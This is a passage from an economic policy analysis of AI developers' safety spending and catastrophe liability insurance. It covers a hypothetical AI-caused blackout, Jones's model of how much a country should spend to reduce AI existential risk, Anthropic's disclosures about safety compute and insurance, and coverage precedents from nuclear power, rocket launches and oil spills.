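Some safety spending, such as on better computer security, protects only the developer's own systems. But a method for detecting deception in AI models may work on everyone's models once its inventor publishes it.

Suppose three developers each run a system with the blackout's risk, each would have to pay the full $160 billion, and research by any of them makes all three systems safer. Each dollar now prevents three times as much harm, so the best total for research is $3.18 billion (ln 24). But each developer counts only its own savings, so none has a reason to spend more once the total reaches $2.08 billion. If one of them pays that much, the others will pay nothing. Each system then has a 0.63 percent yearly risk, compared with 0.21 percent at the best total.

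So even developers that could pay for all the harm they cause would spend too little on shared research. Trout adds that safety research is largely a fixed cost paid before any sales, so more competition can leave each company with fewer sales to cover it. A developer has some interest in its rivals' safety, because one company's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation. But each company benefits from that reputation whether or not it helps protect it, so it can leave that work to its rivals.

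With joint funding, the three developers would reach the best total for safety spending if each agreed to pay $1.06 billion on condition that the others did too. Each would then spend only about half of what it would be willing to spend alone.

### Spending more or releasing later

Some precautions take time as well as money. For example, a developer can't gain six months of experience with a model in a week, however many people it hires.

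Suppose safety spending can affect only half of the 5 percent risk if the developer releases its system now. The best budget is then $1.39 billion, and spending plus expected harm comes to $6.39 billion. If waiting six months would let spending affect the whole risk, the total falls to $3.08 billion. The delay is good for society if it costs less than the difference, about $3.3 billion.

The developer with $30 billion, by contrast, would gain only about $95 million by waiting. If it released now, it would spend nothing on safety and expect to pay $1.5 billion in damages. If it waited, its safety spending and expected damages would total $1.41 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $180 million a day, so a developer of that size could lose more than $95 million in sales from even a short delay. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it needs a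 "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, The Indian Express reports.

When a developer delays, some of the sales it loses go to competitors, so the delay usually costs society less than it costs the developer. But if customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards, the delay may not make anyone safer.

Developers sometimes accept delays over safety or security concerns. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. These decisions don't show whether the developers waited long enough.

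### How much should society spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to a whole country. Jones asks what share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, the United States should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone.

He starts by assuming that preventing a death is worth $10 million. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly GDP of about $85,000 per person. If the danger will arrive within 20 years, people might reasonably spend 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it. But this assumes the money would remove all of the risk.

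His full model drops that assumption. The risk after spending *x* per person is

*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)*

Here *δ₀* is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the largest share of it that spending can remove, *N* is the number of people and *α* measures how well spending works. This is the blackout's curve with a floor added, because some of the risk remains however much people spend.

In his main case, Jones assumes a one-time risk of 1 percent that arrives after ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. He values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, about 180 times average annual consumption per person, and reduces this figure because people will have fewer years left when the danger arrives. He gives no weight to future generations.

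The best amount to spend again depends on a logarithm. The main difference from the developer's rule is that the country's spending leaves people with noticeably less to live on, which makes each further dollar harder to give up. This effect lowers the best amount from about 21 percent of GDP a year to 15.8 percent, or roughly $4.6 trillion a year for ten years.

The table shows what happens when Jones changes one input at a time.

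| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
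| Preventing a death is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Preventing a death is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

A developer should spend the most on safety when that spending works moderately well. If it works badly, it is not worth much, and if it works very well, a smaller amount is enough.

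Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including initial risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was small, spending did little to reduce it, or both. If the main case's other inputs are kept, the best spending is zero at an initial risk of 0.1 percent. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the best spending was zero in about 13 percent of the simulations.

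The weakest input is how well spending reduces risk, because Jones has no data on it. His main assumption is pessimistic, since it takes about $29 trillion to lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If 1 percent of a single year's GDP could remove half of the removable risk, his formula would give about 0.9 percent of GDP a year, or about $250 billion, instead of 15.8 percent. Even that lower figure supports spending far more than companies spend now, provided there are useful ways to spend it. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify.

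A larger share is more plausible if it includes income lost by slowing AI down. Jones compares AI with COVID-19, when the United States lost almost 4 percent of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Most of that was lost output, so no one had to find a way to spend it. He concedes that the comparison is loose and that no one showed that 4 percent was the right amount.

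The model assumes that someone will build advanced AI. In earlier work, summarized in the slides, Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept if AI would otherwise raise economic growth to 10 percent a year. Under one common assumption about how much people value extra income, they would accept a 33 percent risk. If extra income matters less to people who are already rich, they would accept 2 percent or less. But if AI also halved death rates, they would accept about 25 percent even then, because they would otherwise face a high risk of dying from other causes. The case for delaying AI therefore depends heavily on how many lives it would save and how soon.

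A single developer would pay for the precautions while everyone else received most of the benefit, so none of these figures is a budget for one developer. Jones asks whether governments should tax the specialized chips that run AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

### Setting aside a fixed share

A simpler approach is to require developers to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large AI companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use.

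A fixed share of the research budget can be far from the best amount to spend on safety. If two developers face the same blackout risk and have research budgets of $3 billion and $30 billion, a third of the budget would be $1 billion for one and $10 billion for the other, but the best amount for both is $2.08 billion. The larger developer may well build more dangerous systems, but if spending reduces risk along the same curve as for the blackout, a risk ten times as high would raise the best amount by only $2.3 billion.

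The share has practical advantages, though. People can apply it without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. It does not shrink when a developer has few assets, and if every company must meet it, none falls behind by complying. Setting it as a minimum for companies that would otherwise spend almost nothing may be better than waiting for a precise estimate.

It also gives companies a reason to relabel their work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more profitable, so a company could call the same project safety research or product development. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, address a related problem by focusing on the work they want to limit. Companies would log how they use their computing power and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In the paper's illustration, slowing down cuts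 that share from 66 to 20 percent, and 51 percent then goes to serving customers. They argue that basic logs would be too easy to manipulate and that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent.

Much of the computing power moved away from capabilities research could go to customers rather than safety. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would also leave that choice open. Its paper *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* proposes setting thresholds for dangerous automated research. A company that passed one would have an incentive to move resources to serving users, developing applications, or making the research safer. Unlike a fixed share, this ties the shift to evidence of danger, but it works only if someone can detect the danger in time.

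### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20 went to safety work. That work includes alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

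News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as the share of computing power for AI-driven research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven research, in which case it wouldn't measure safety spending. The 6 percent figure is therefore safer to use.

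The 6 percent and the proposed third measure different things. The third applies to a whole research budget, including salaries, while Anthropic counted only the computing power it used in one week. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and notes that some safety research relies more on people than on computers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Safety could therefore take a larger share of its research budget than of its computing power.

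The 6 percent figure is also hard to convert to dollars. The draft prospectus gave no total for safety research, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. Six percent of that is about $540 million, not counting salaries. If July was typical, the actual computing cost of safety work was lower, because the 6 percent applies only to research.

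The draft also said that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. The cost of a safety project therefore includes whatever those people and computers would otherwise have produced, which may be worth more than their pay and the price of the chips. The draft called the returns on Anthropic's safety investments unclear, so even a full account of the spending would not show whether the last dollar spent prevented a dollar of harm.

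## How much coverage should a developer carry?

A policy limit can reasonably be lower than the full value of the harm, but how much lower depends on whom the policy is meant to help.

In the hypothetical blackout, 10,000 people died. The victims' financial needs were $45 billion, and the full value of the harm was $160 billion. The developer had $30 billion in assets available to pay claims. Its policy limit would vary widely depending on which of five rules was used to set it.

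| Rule | Limit for the blackout | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs to protect its own finances | probably nothing | protect shareholders |
| Victims' financial needs, less payable assets | $15 billion | pay victims' bills and replace lost support |
| Full value, less payable assets | $130 billion | make someone pay for the whole harm |
| Largest loss above a stated probability | nothing or $160 billion, depending on the probability | give regulators a fixed standard |
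| Whatever the market will sell | up to about $0.5 billion | keep coverage obtainable |

### A limit that suits the shareholders

If a court awards the full $160 billion, most of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses beyond the developer's own $30 billion, so the developer is better off buying no insurance.

A smaller award can reverse that preference. Suppose the court awards $45 billion, but bankruptcy would also destroy $50 billion of future profits. The shareholders would then lose $80 billion, so a fair premium for $45 billion of coverage is well worth paying. The victims need $45 billion in both cases, but the shareholders prefer full coverage in this case and no coverage in the earlier one.

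Trout reports that business clients practically require developers to carry general liability and cyber insurance. But these policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure, so they would pay nothing after the blackout.

### A limit that meets victims' needs

With $15 billion of coverage and $30 billion of its own, the developer could pay for all the victims' financial losses, but only if those losses were paid first. If courts awarded full-value damages and all claims ranked equally, households and businesses would collect only $8.4 billion of their $30 billion.

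The rule also works only if the developer still has its $30 billion when the claims arrive. A disaster could drive away customers and investors while suppliers demand payment. If $20 billion were gone by the time of judgment, compensating the victims would take $35 billion of coverage instead of $15 billion.

The order in which the developer's assets and its insurance are used also matters. According to Trout, Weil would have the insurance start only after the developer has used up its own assets. The developer could still lose its full $30 billion, so the policy does little to weaken its incentive to take care.

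### A limit that covers the full value

A $130 billion policy would bring the total available to $160 billion. The policy is meant to improve safety, but it would do so only if the premium depended on the developer's own risk.

Suppose the insurer can see every precaution and sets a fair premium based on what it sees. Under the larger policy, the developer bears the whole expected harm through its assets and its premium, so it would choose the best safety budget, $2.08 billion a year. Under the $15 billion policy, it would spend $0.81 billion. If the premium didn't depend on precautions, the developer would spend $0.41 billion under either policy, the same as without insurance.

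So a needs-based policy leaves a gap in safety spending, which regulation or fines would have to close. The full-value policy could close the gap in theory, but it would pay families far more than the support they lost, and no insurer sells anything close to it.

### A limit based on probability

A regulator could instead set a probability cutoff and require coverage for the largest loss that is at least that likely. At the best safety budget, the blackout has a 0.63 percent chance of happening each year, so the developer would need no coverage for it under a cutoff of 1 in 100, but would need the full $160 billion under a cutoff of 1 in 1,000.

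The rule treats every developer alike and doesn't depend on a developer's finances. But it doesn't account for how bad losses beyond the cutoff could be. It also gives a developer a strong reason to argue that its worst scenario is slightly less likely than the cutoff, and nobody can measure AI risk probabilities well enough to settle the argument.

### A limit the market will sell

The simplest rule is to require developers to carry as much coverage as insurers will offer. Insurers who spoke to Trout suggested that they might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, and he expects that they won't offer much more than $500 million. A law that required more might stop development because developers couldn't buy a policy, which Trout calls a pyrrhic victory.

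But the market's limit depends on how much risk insurers are willing to take. If a serious accident frightened them into selling less coverage, the required amount would fall just as the danger looked greater. The amount on sale also depends partly on the law, because few insurers will develop a product that nobody has to buy.

### What a limit achieves when losses are heavy-tailed

The blackout is a single accident of known size, but a real policy has to cover accidents of many sizes. The Pareto distribution is a standard way to describe heavy-tailed losses. In this illustration, every accident does at least $1 billion of harm, and the chance that it does at least *x* billion is

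*P(X ≥ x) = x^(−α)*

The exponent *α* measures how quickly large losses become rare, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail. When *α* is 1.2, about 6 percent of these accidents do at least $10 billion of harm and 0.4 percent do at least $100 billion.

For exponents above 1, the average loss is *α/(α − 1)* billion, or $6 billion at 1.2. A policy pays the loss or the limit, whichever is smaller. To find its expected payout, we go through the coverage dollar by dollar and add up the chance that the loss reaches each dollar. Dividing by the average loss gives the share of the expected loss that a limit of *L* billion covers:

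*share = 1 − L^(1−α)/α*, if *L* is at least 1

*share = L(α − 1)/α*, if *L* is less than 1

| Exponent | Average loss | Limit of $300 million | $2 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $11 billion | 3% | 15% | 33% | 46% |
| 1.2 | $6 billion | 5% | 27% | 54% | 71% |
| 1.5 | $3 billion | 10% | 53% | 85% | 95% |
| 2 | $2 billion | 15% | 75% | 98% | over 99% |

At an exponent of 1.2, a $20 billion policy would cover the whole loss in 97 percent of accidents but only 54 percent of the expected loss, because losses above the limit exceed it by $100 billion on average. A limit can therefore look generous in nearly every accident seen so far and still leave almost half of the expected harm uncovered.

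Raising the limit from $20 billion to $200 billion would cover another 17 percent of the expected loss. If the chance of an accident is 1 percent a year, that extra coverage has an expected payout of about $10 million a year. If insurers had to set aside the whole $180 billion and wanted an extra 5 percent a year for tying it up, they would have to charge about $9 billion a year. Real insurers set aside less than the full limit when they can spread their risks, so this overstates the price, perhaps by a lot. But the need to set money aside can still make coverage for the largest losses cost far more than its expected payout.

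Nobody knows the right exponent for AI accidents. Estimating it takes a record of many large losses, which AI does not have. Small errors matter because a $20 billion limit covers 33 percent of the expected loss at an exponent of 1.1 and 85 percent at 1.5. At an exponent of 1 or less, the average loss is infinite and no finite limit covers a measurable share of it. Actual losses have an upper bound, however. If the worst possible accident cost $10 trillion, the $20 billion limit would cover 62 percent of the expected loss at an exponent of 1.2, compared with 54 percent if losses were unbounded.

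### Nuclear power

US law already sets how much liability coverage several industries must carry for catastrophic accidents. For nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires coverage in layers, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Each reactor site must carry as much liability insurance as companies will sell, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors cover the excess, paying an equal share for each reactor, up to about $158 million.

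| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | insurers of the site where the accident happened | $0.5 billion |
| Second | owners of 95 reactors, at $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent on the second layer | the same owners | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | about $16.3 billion |

The law caps the industry's liability at this total. Congress would decide whether victims should get more, and the law does not specify where the extra money would come from. Victims might also have to wait. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the whole second layer would take more than six years.

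A site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year for its first layer of coverage, a $500 million policy, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That premium is about 0.2 percent of the limit. For catastrophic AI coverage of a few hundred million dollars, the insurers Trout spoke to suggested 6 to 10 percent a year. At that price, an insurer could pay out the full limit every 10 to 17 years and still break even, before expenses. Nuclear insurers can estimate risk from decades of inspections and claims, so part of the difference is probably a charge for uncertainty about the AI risk.

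No US accident has used up the first layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million. They advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and covered lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. Money that is ready in advance can reach people quickly, whatever the limit. After the accident, the NRC also worried that owners might be unable to afford to clean up their own sites, and it now requires $1.06 billion of insurance for that, more than twice the first layer for the public.

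The far larger Fukushima disaster in 2011 has caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar US accident, with three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion. That would cover just over half of the damages and leave Congress to decide what to do about the remaining $42 billion or more.

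That limit depends on how the law counts reactors. Three large reactors count separately, but several small modular reactors at one plant count as one when the owners' shares come due. The owners of six 120-megawatt reactors at one plant would owe up to $165.9 million in total, instead of $995.6 million if each reactor counted separately. Lawmakers would face the same choice with AI insurance. The same dollar minimum could provide very different amounts of protection depending on whether it applied per developer, per model or per accident.

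### Rocket launches

The coverage rule for commercial rocket launches starts from the "maximum probable loss", which is estimated by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that licenses them. For harm to third parties, this is the largest loss with at least a 1-in-10-million chance of happening. The FAA's *Financial Responsibility* warns that the actual cost may be higher.

The FAA then caps the third-party insurance a launch company must carry at $500 million, or at the most the world market sells at a reasonable cost if that is less, according to *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The federal government covers claims above that insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. Congress had set this coverage to lapse in September 2025, but SpaceNews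 reports that a defense bill included an extension through September 2028.

If lawmakers copied this rule for AI, the cap would largely determine how much coverage a developer must carry. In the Pareto illustration, suppose an accident doing at least $1 billion of harm has a 1 percent chance each year. The largest loss with a yearly probability of at least *p* is then *(0.01/p)^(1/α)* billion dollars.

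| Cutoff, per year | Exponent of 1.2 | Exponent of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $6.8 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $46 billion | $22 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $14.7 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

At the cutoff for launches, the loss is in the trillions with either exponent, so the developer would buy $500 million of coverage. A probability rule works much better for rockets, because debris can fall only on a limited area and the FAA can estimate how many people are there.

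The estimate also depends on the dollar value assigned to each casualty. FAA (2021) describes an earlier method that used $3 million. At that rate, the blackout's deaths would total $30 billion, compared with $15 billion of lost support and a full value of $130 billion. The US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, values preventing a death at $14.2 million when it judges safety rules. The department's figures therefore follow the pattern in Cook and Graham's model, with a lower value per person for insurance than for prevention, although the two figures measure different things and come from different years.

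Launch rules also address the risk that a company's money will be gone when a claim comes due. A company can set money aside or put it in escrow instead of buying insurance, but it can't rely on its balance sheet alone. If its policy has a deductible, the company must hold that amount in funds that nobody else has a claim on. The insurer has to pay even if the launch company goes bankrupt, breaks the policy's conditions or stops paying its premium. If an AI law defined payable assets the same way, a developer could not count cash it had already promised to its suppliers.

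### Oil spills

The law caps the damages a company owes for each offshore oil spill at $167.8 million, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2023), which regulates offshore drilling. The company must also pay all the costs of removing the oil.

The cap was $75 million when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, and it stayed there until January 2015. BP has put its total cost for the spill at about $65 billion, including cleanup and fines, which were never subject to the cap. Claims for lost income and property damage alone ran to many billions of dollars. Victims collected them because BP was rich enough to pay and agreed not to rely on the cap. If a small company had caused the same spill, most of the claims would probably have gone unpaid.

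The cap had also lost much of its value by then. Congress set it in 1990, and inflation had cut its real value by more than two-fifths before the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2014) raised it to $133.65 million to match consumer prices. A fixed minimum for AI could become outdated much sooner, because AI systems and the companies that build them change far faster than oil rigs do.

None of the three industries has to insure against the full cost of a catastrophe. The nuclear and launch rules require only as much insurance as insurers will sell, with other money covering losses beyond that. The oil cap was not based on an estimate of the worst spill, and adjusting it for inflation has not brought it closer to one. Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon both cost far more than the legal amounts, so these precedents are better evidence of what lawmakers will accept than of how much compensation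 victims need.

### A mandate of $100 million or $2 billion

Few people have proposed a dollar figure for AI developers. Trout gives two, as examples of a weak law and a strong one. Under the weak law, many developers and the businesses that use their models would carry about $100 million of coverage for all kinds of harm. Under the strong law, only the few frontier developers would carry $2 billion or more, for named catastrophes that insurers could not exclude.

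| | $100 million | $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the $15 billion that victims of the blackout would still need | 0.7% | 13% |
| Share of expected loss in the Pareto illustration, at an exponent of 1.2 | 2% | 27% |
| Yearly premium | $0.3–3 million, at 0.3–3% of the limit | $120–200 million, at 6–10% of the limit |

The premium for $100 million of coverage is based on the usual range for insurance against technology errors, so it would be too low for a policy that really covered catastrophes. The premium for $2 billion is based on rates that insurers suggested for much smaller policies, and the real price could be higher.

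Trout expects several insurers to compete for the $100 million policies. He thinks the law would change little, because it would mostly rearrange coverage for small accidents that developers can already insure against. With so little at stake in each policy, an insurer might assign catastrophic risk to an employee who already has a full workload.

Coverage of $2 billion would help victims more, but Trout doesn't base the figure on an estimate of their needs. He wants an amount large enough that some institution has to specialize in understanding catastrophic AI risk. That aim is sensible, but he doesn't show that $2 billion would achieve it or that $1 billion would not.

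The largest developers could afford $2 billion of coverage more easily than they could find an insurer to sell it. Anthropic, with revenue of $180 million a day, would earn the $120 million annual premium in less than a day. But Trout expects the supply of coverage to run out well below $2 billion, so his strong law would need a new insurer, owned by the developers or formed under government pressure. A smaller company could not easily pay the premium, which is one reason to apply such a law only to frontier developers.

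Weil also favors a required minimum but names no figure. He would have the government set an amount that varies with a developer's circumstances and covers only what he calls the insurable layer, the harms that private capital can pay for. In practice, developers would have to buy roughly as much coverage as insurers will sell, though officials could push insurers to offer more. He accepts that an expensive premium might make a company slow down or change direction, and considers that an intended effect of the system.

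### Could developers survive a $20 billion liability?

Rules that subtract payable assets require knowing how much a developer can pay. Trout tested this by asking whether each company would become insolvent if it suddenly owed $20 billion. He chose that figure because it seemed to be about the most coverage any company has, even after combining several policies.

In mid-2025, developers varied widely in their ability to pay $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had assets and revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so Trout thought paying that much was extremely unlikely to ruin them. He thought smaller companies such as Mistral, worth about $6 billion, and Cohere, with yearly revenue of about $100 million, probably could not pay. Anthropic, which he estimated had yearly revenue of about $2 billion and was worth $60 billion, might have survived by raising money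 if its investors did not panic. OpenAI was worth $300 billion but had lost about $5 billion in 2024, so it too would have depended on new investment.

Anthropic now passes this test easily. A $20 billion award would take about 15 percent of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments it held in June 2026. If the accident also halved its revenue for a year, measured at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, it would lose about another $34 billion. The two losses together would use up about two-fifths of the money.

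The test also has to account for Anthropic's $450 billion of cloud agreements. An accident that made customers or regulators distrust its models for several years could leave it unable to pay its cloud bills, even if the award did not ruin it.

The four large technology companies could almost certainly still pay $20 billion. To pay that much, Mistral would have had to more than triple its 2025 value and then turn all of it into cash. Trout's doubt about OpenAI still applies to any developer that relies on investors to cover its losses. A high valuation is a poor substitute for cash because it may disappear in the same week as the accident.

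The table shows the results of the two rules that subtract payable assets for three developers, in billions of dollars. The richest developer has roughly as much as Anthropic reported having.

| Payable assets | Needs-based coverage | Full-value coverage | Needs-based coverage, 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 159 | 179 |
| 30 | 15 | 130 | 150 |
| 130 | 0 | 30 | 50 |

Under the needs-based rule, the richest developer would not have to buy any coverage for the blackout. The poorest would need $44 billion of coverage, which it could neither find nor afford. This may be the right result if each of them could cause a $45 billion disaster, since a company that cannot pay for such a disaster should perhaps not take the risk. But the rule would also favor the largest companies, and a small developer with a less capable model may be much less dangerous.

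Trout concluded from his test that a lack of money to pay damages is not the industry's biggest problem. He doubts that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, or Elon Musk, who runs xAI, would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. For a $20 billion accident, Anthropic's finances support his conclusion about money, since another $20 billion of insurance would raise what it could pay by only about 15 percent. But an award of $160 billion would exceed Anthropic's cash by $28 billion. Trout offers his guess about Altman and Musk as a gut feeling, and it depends on how well he understands the two men.

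The growth in developers' assets also creates a problem for Trout's earlier proposal. In 2024 he argued for a liability cap well above what developers could pay themselves, backed by compulsory insurance. For a company with $130 billion in assets, the cap might be about $200 billion. He estimates that insurance could cover about $20 billion at most, so some other source would have to supply the remaining $50 billion.

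### Does any law set a minimum?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. These address transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None appears to require developers to carry a specific amount of liability coverage.

Congress has not set a minimum either. Senators have discussed requiring developers to take reasonable precautions and letting the commerce secretary ask for proof that they had, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters gave the proposal poor odds of becoming law even if Congress passed it. A House bill called the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors, and Weil suggests amending it to require insurance.

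The Trump administration has begun to rely on legal liability to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects this to lead to conflicts over who pays. A developer can only pay what it has, so the lack of a minimum level of coverage matters more under this policy.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the main duties in Anthropic's draft federal bill. They include testing, safety plans, outside evaluation and incident reports, but not insurance. The government could ask a judge to block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape, but the developer would not have to show that it could pay that amount.

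## How much will insurers cover, and who could stand behind the rest?

No law sets a minimum, so a developer carries whatever coverage it chooses to buy and insurers agree to sell. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. In the blackout example, the victims would still need $15 billion after the developer had paid its $30 billion, and coverage the size of OpenAI's would pay 2 percent of that shortfall.

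The market may have grown since then, but probably not by much. George Lewin-Smith runs Testudo, a company that insures AI risks. He told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of coverage and could afford it, but that nobody sells it (Hindustan Times). He benefits if people believe that demand exceeds supply, but the policies on sale support his claim.

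### What insurers sell in late 2026

The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes Munich Re's product, on sale since 2018, as a performance warranty. It pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level or if its outputs discriminate. Such a warranty mainly protects people who rely on the model, so it would do little for a stranger injured by an AI agent.

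Three firms also sell AI liability policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers share large risks. One, Armilla AI, bases its decisions on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. Another, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies AI models.

Developers also have ordinary business insurance policies. Trout reports that insurance brokers generally expect these to pay for most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots. Few of these policies mention AI, but courts tend to resolve unclear wording in the policyholder's favor.

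Insurance would cover less of a catastrophe, partly because of exclusions and partly because policies limit what the insurer pays for a single error, however many people sue. If a company has a $5 million limit per claim and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all of them. With a $50 million limit per claim, the families of the 10,000 people who died in the blackout would get $5,000 each from the insurer, even if the policy's total limit were $300 million.

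### Exclusions in general liability policies

General liability insurance covers injuries and property damage that a business causes to others. It matters for AI because most AI users carry it, including hospitals, factories and delivery companies. In 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which National Law Review describes individually.

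| Form | What the insurer no longer covers |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | bodily injury and property damage, under products and completed-operations coverage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes harms such as defamation. An insurer that uses only CG 40 48 would still cover a claim that an AI system physically injured someone.

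By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not add it to any customer's policy, and Bloomberg Law says the rollout has been limited so far. AIG and Chubb, two of the largest US insurers, can use Verisk's exclusion forms. Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents.

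The wording of exclusions can matter as much as their number. Suppose a delivery driver follows a route that an AI system suggested and hits a cyclist. If the policy excludes claims "arising out of" AI output, the insurer could argue that the route led to the accident. The insurer would have a weaker argument if the policy excluded only claims "for" harm from AI output. Policies written for AI have gaps too. Some cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

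The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk that insurers cover is still "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wants it to stay silent for now. It told leading insurers in October 2026 that it would advise clients to leave any insurer that imposed AI exclusions.

Silent coverage can disappear quickly after a large loss. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism coverage or stopped selling it. Large construction projects stalled because banks would not lend without that coverage, and the federal government had to intervene. Trout thinks an AI catastrophe could have the same effect.

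### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its insurance may not cover all its liabilities. In a passage quoted by National Law Review, it warns that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic adds that it may be unable to buy some AI coverage on reasonable terms, or at all.

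These warnings are not estimates of what insurers would sell. A company has little to lose by disclosing one more risk, and a finance professor points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies planning to sell shares commonly disclose a long list of them.

The filing's more specific disclosures are better evidence. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The cost of insuring its directors and officers is also rising, and it has agreed to uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses with no maximum. Anthropic must itself pay any of those losses that exceed its insurance limits.

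The settlement was only about 1 percent of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June 2026, so the company could easily cover a loss of that size without insurance. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. A company can also form a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, as Google and Microsoft have done. Either arrangement may stop the developer from spending the money on something else, but neither brings in outside money, so the total available to victims stays about the same.

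### Why insurers keep their limits low

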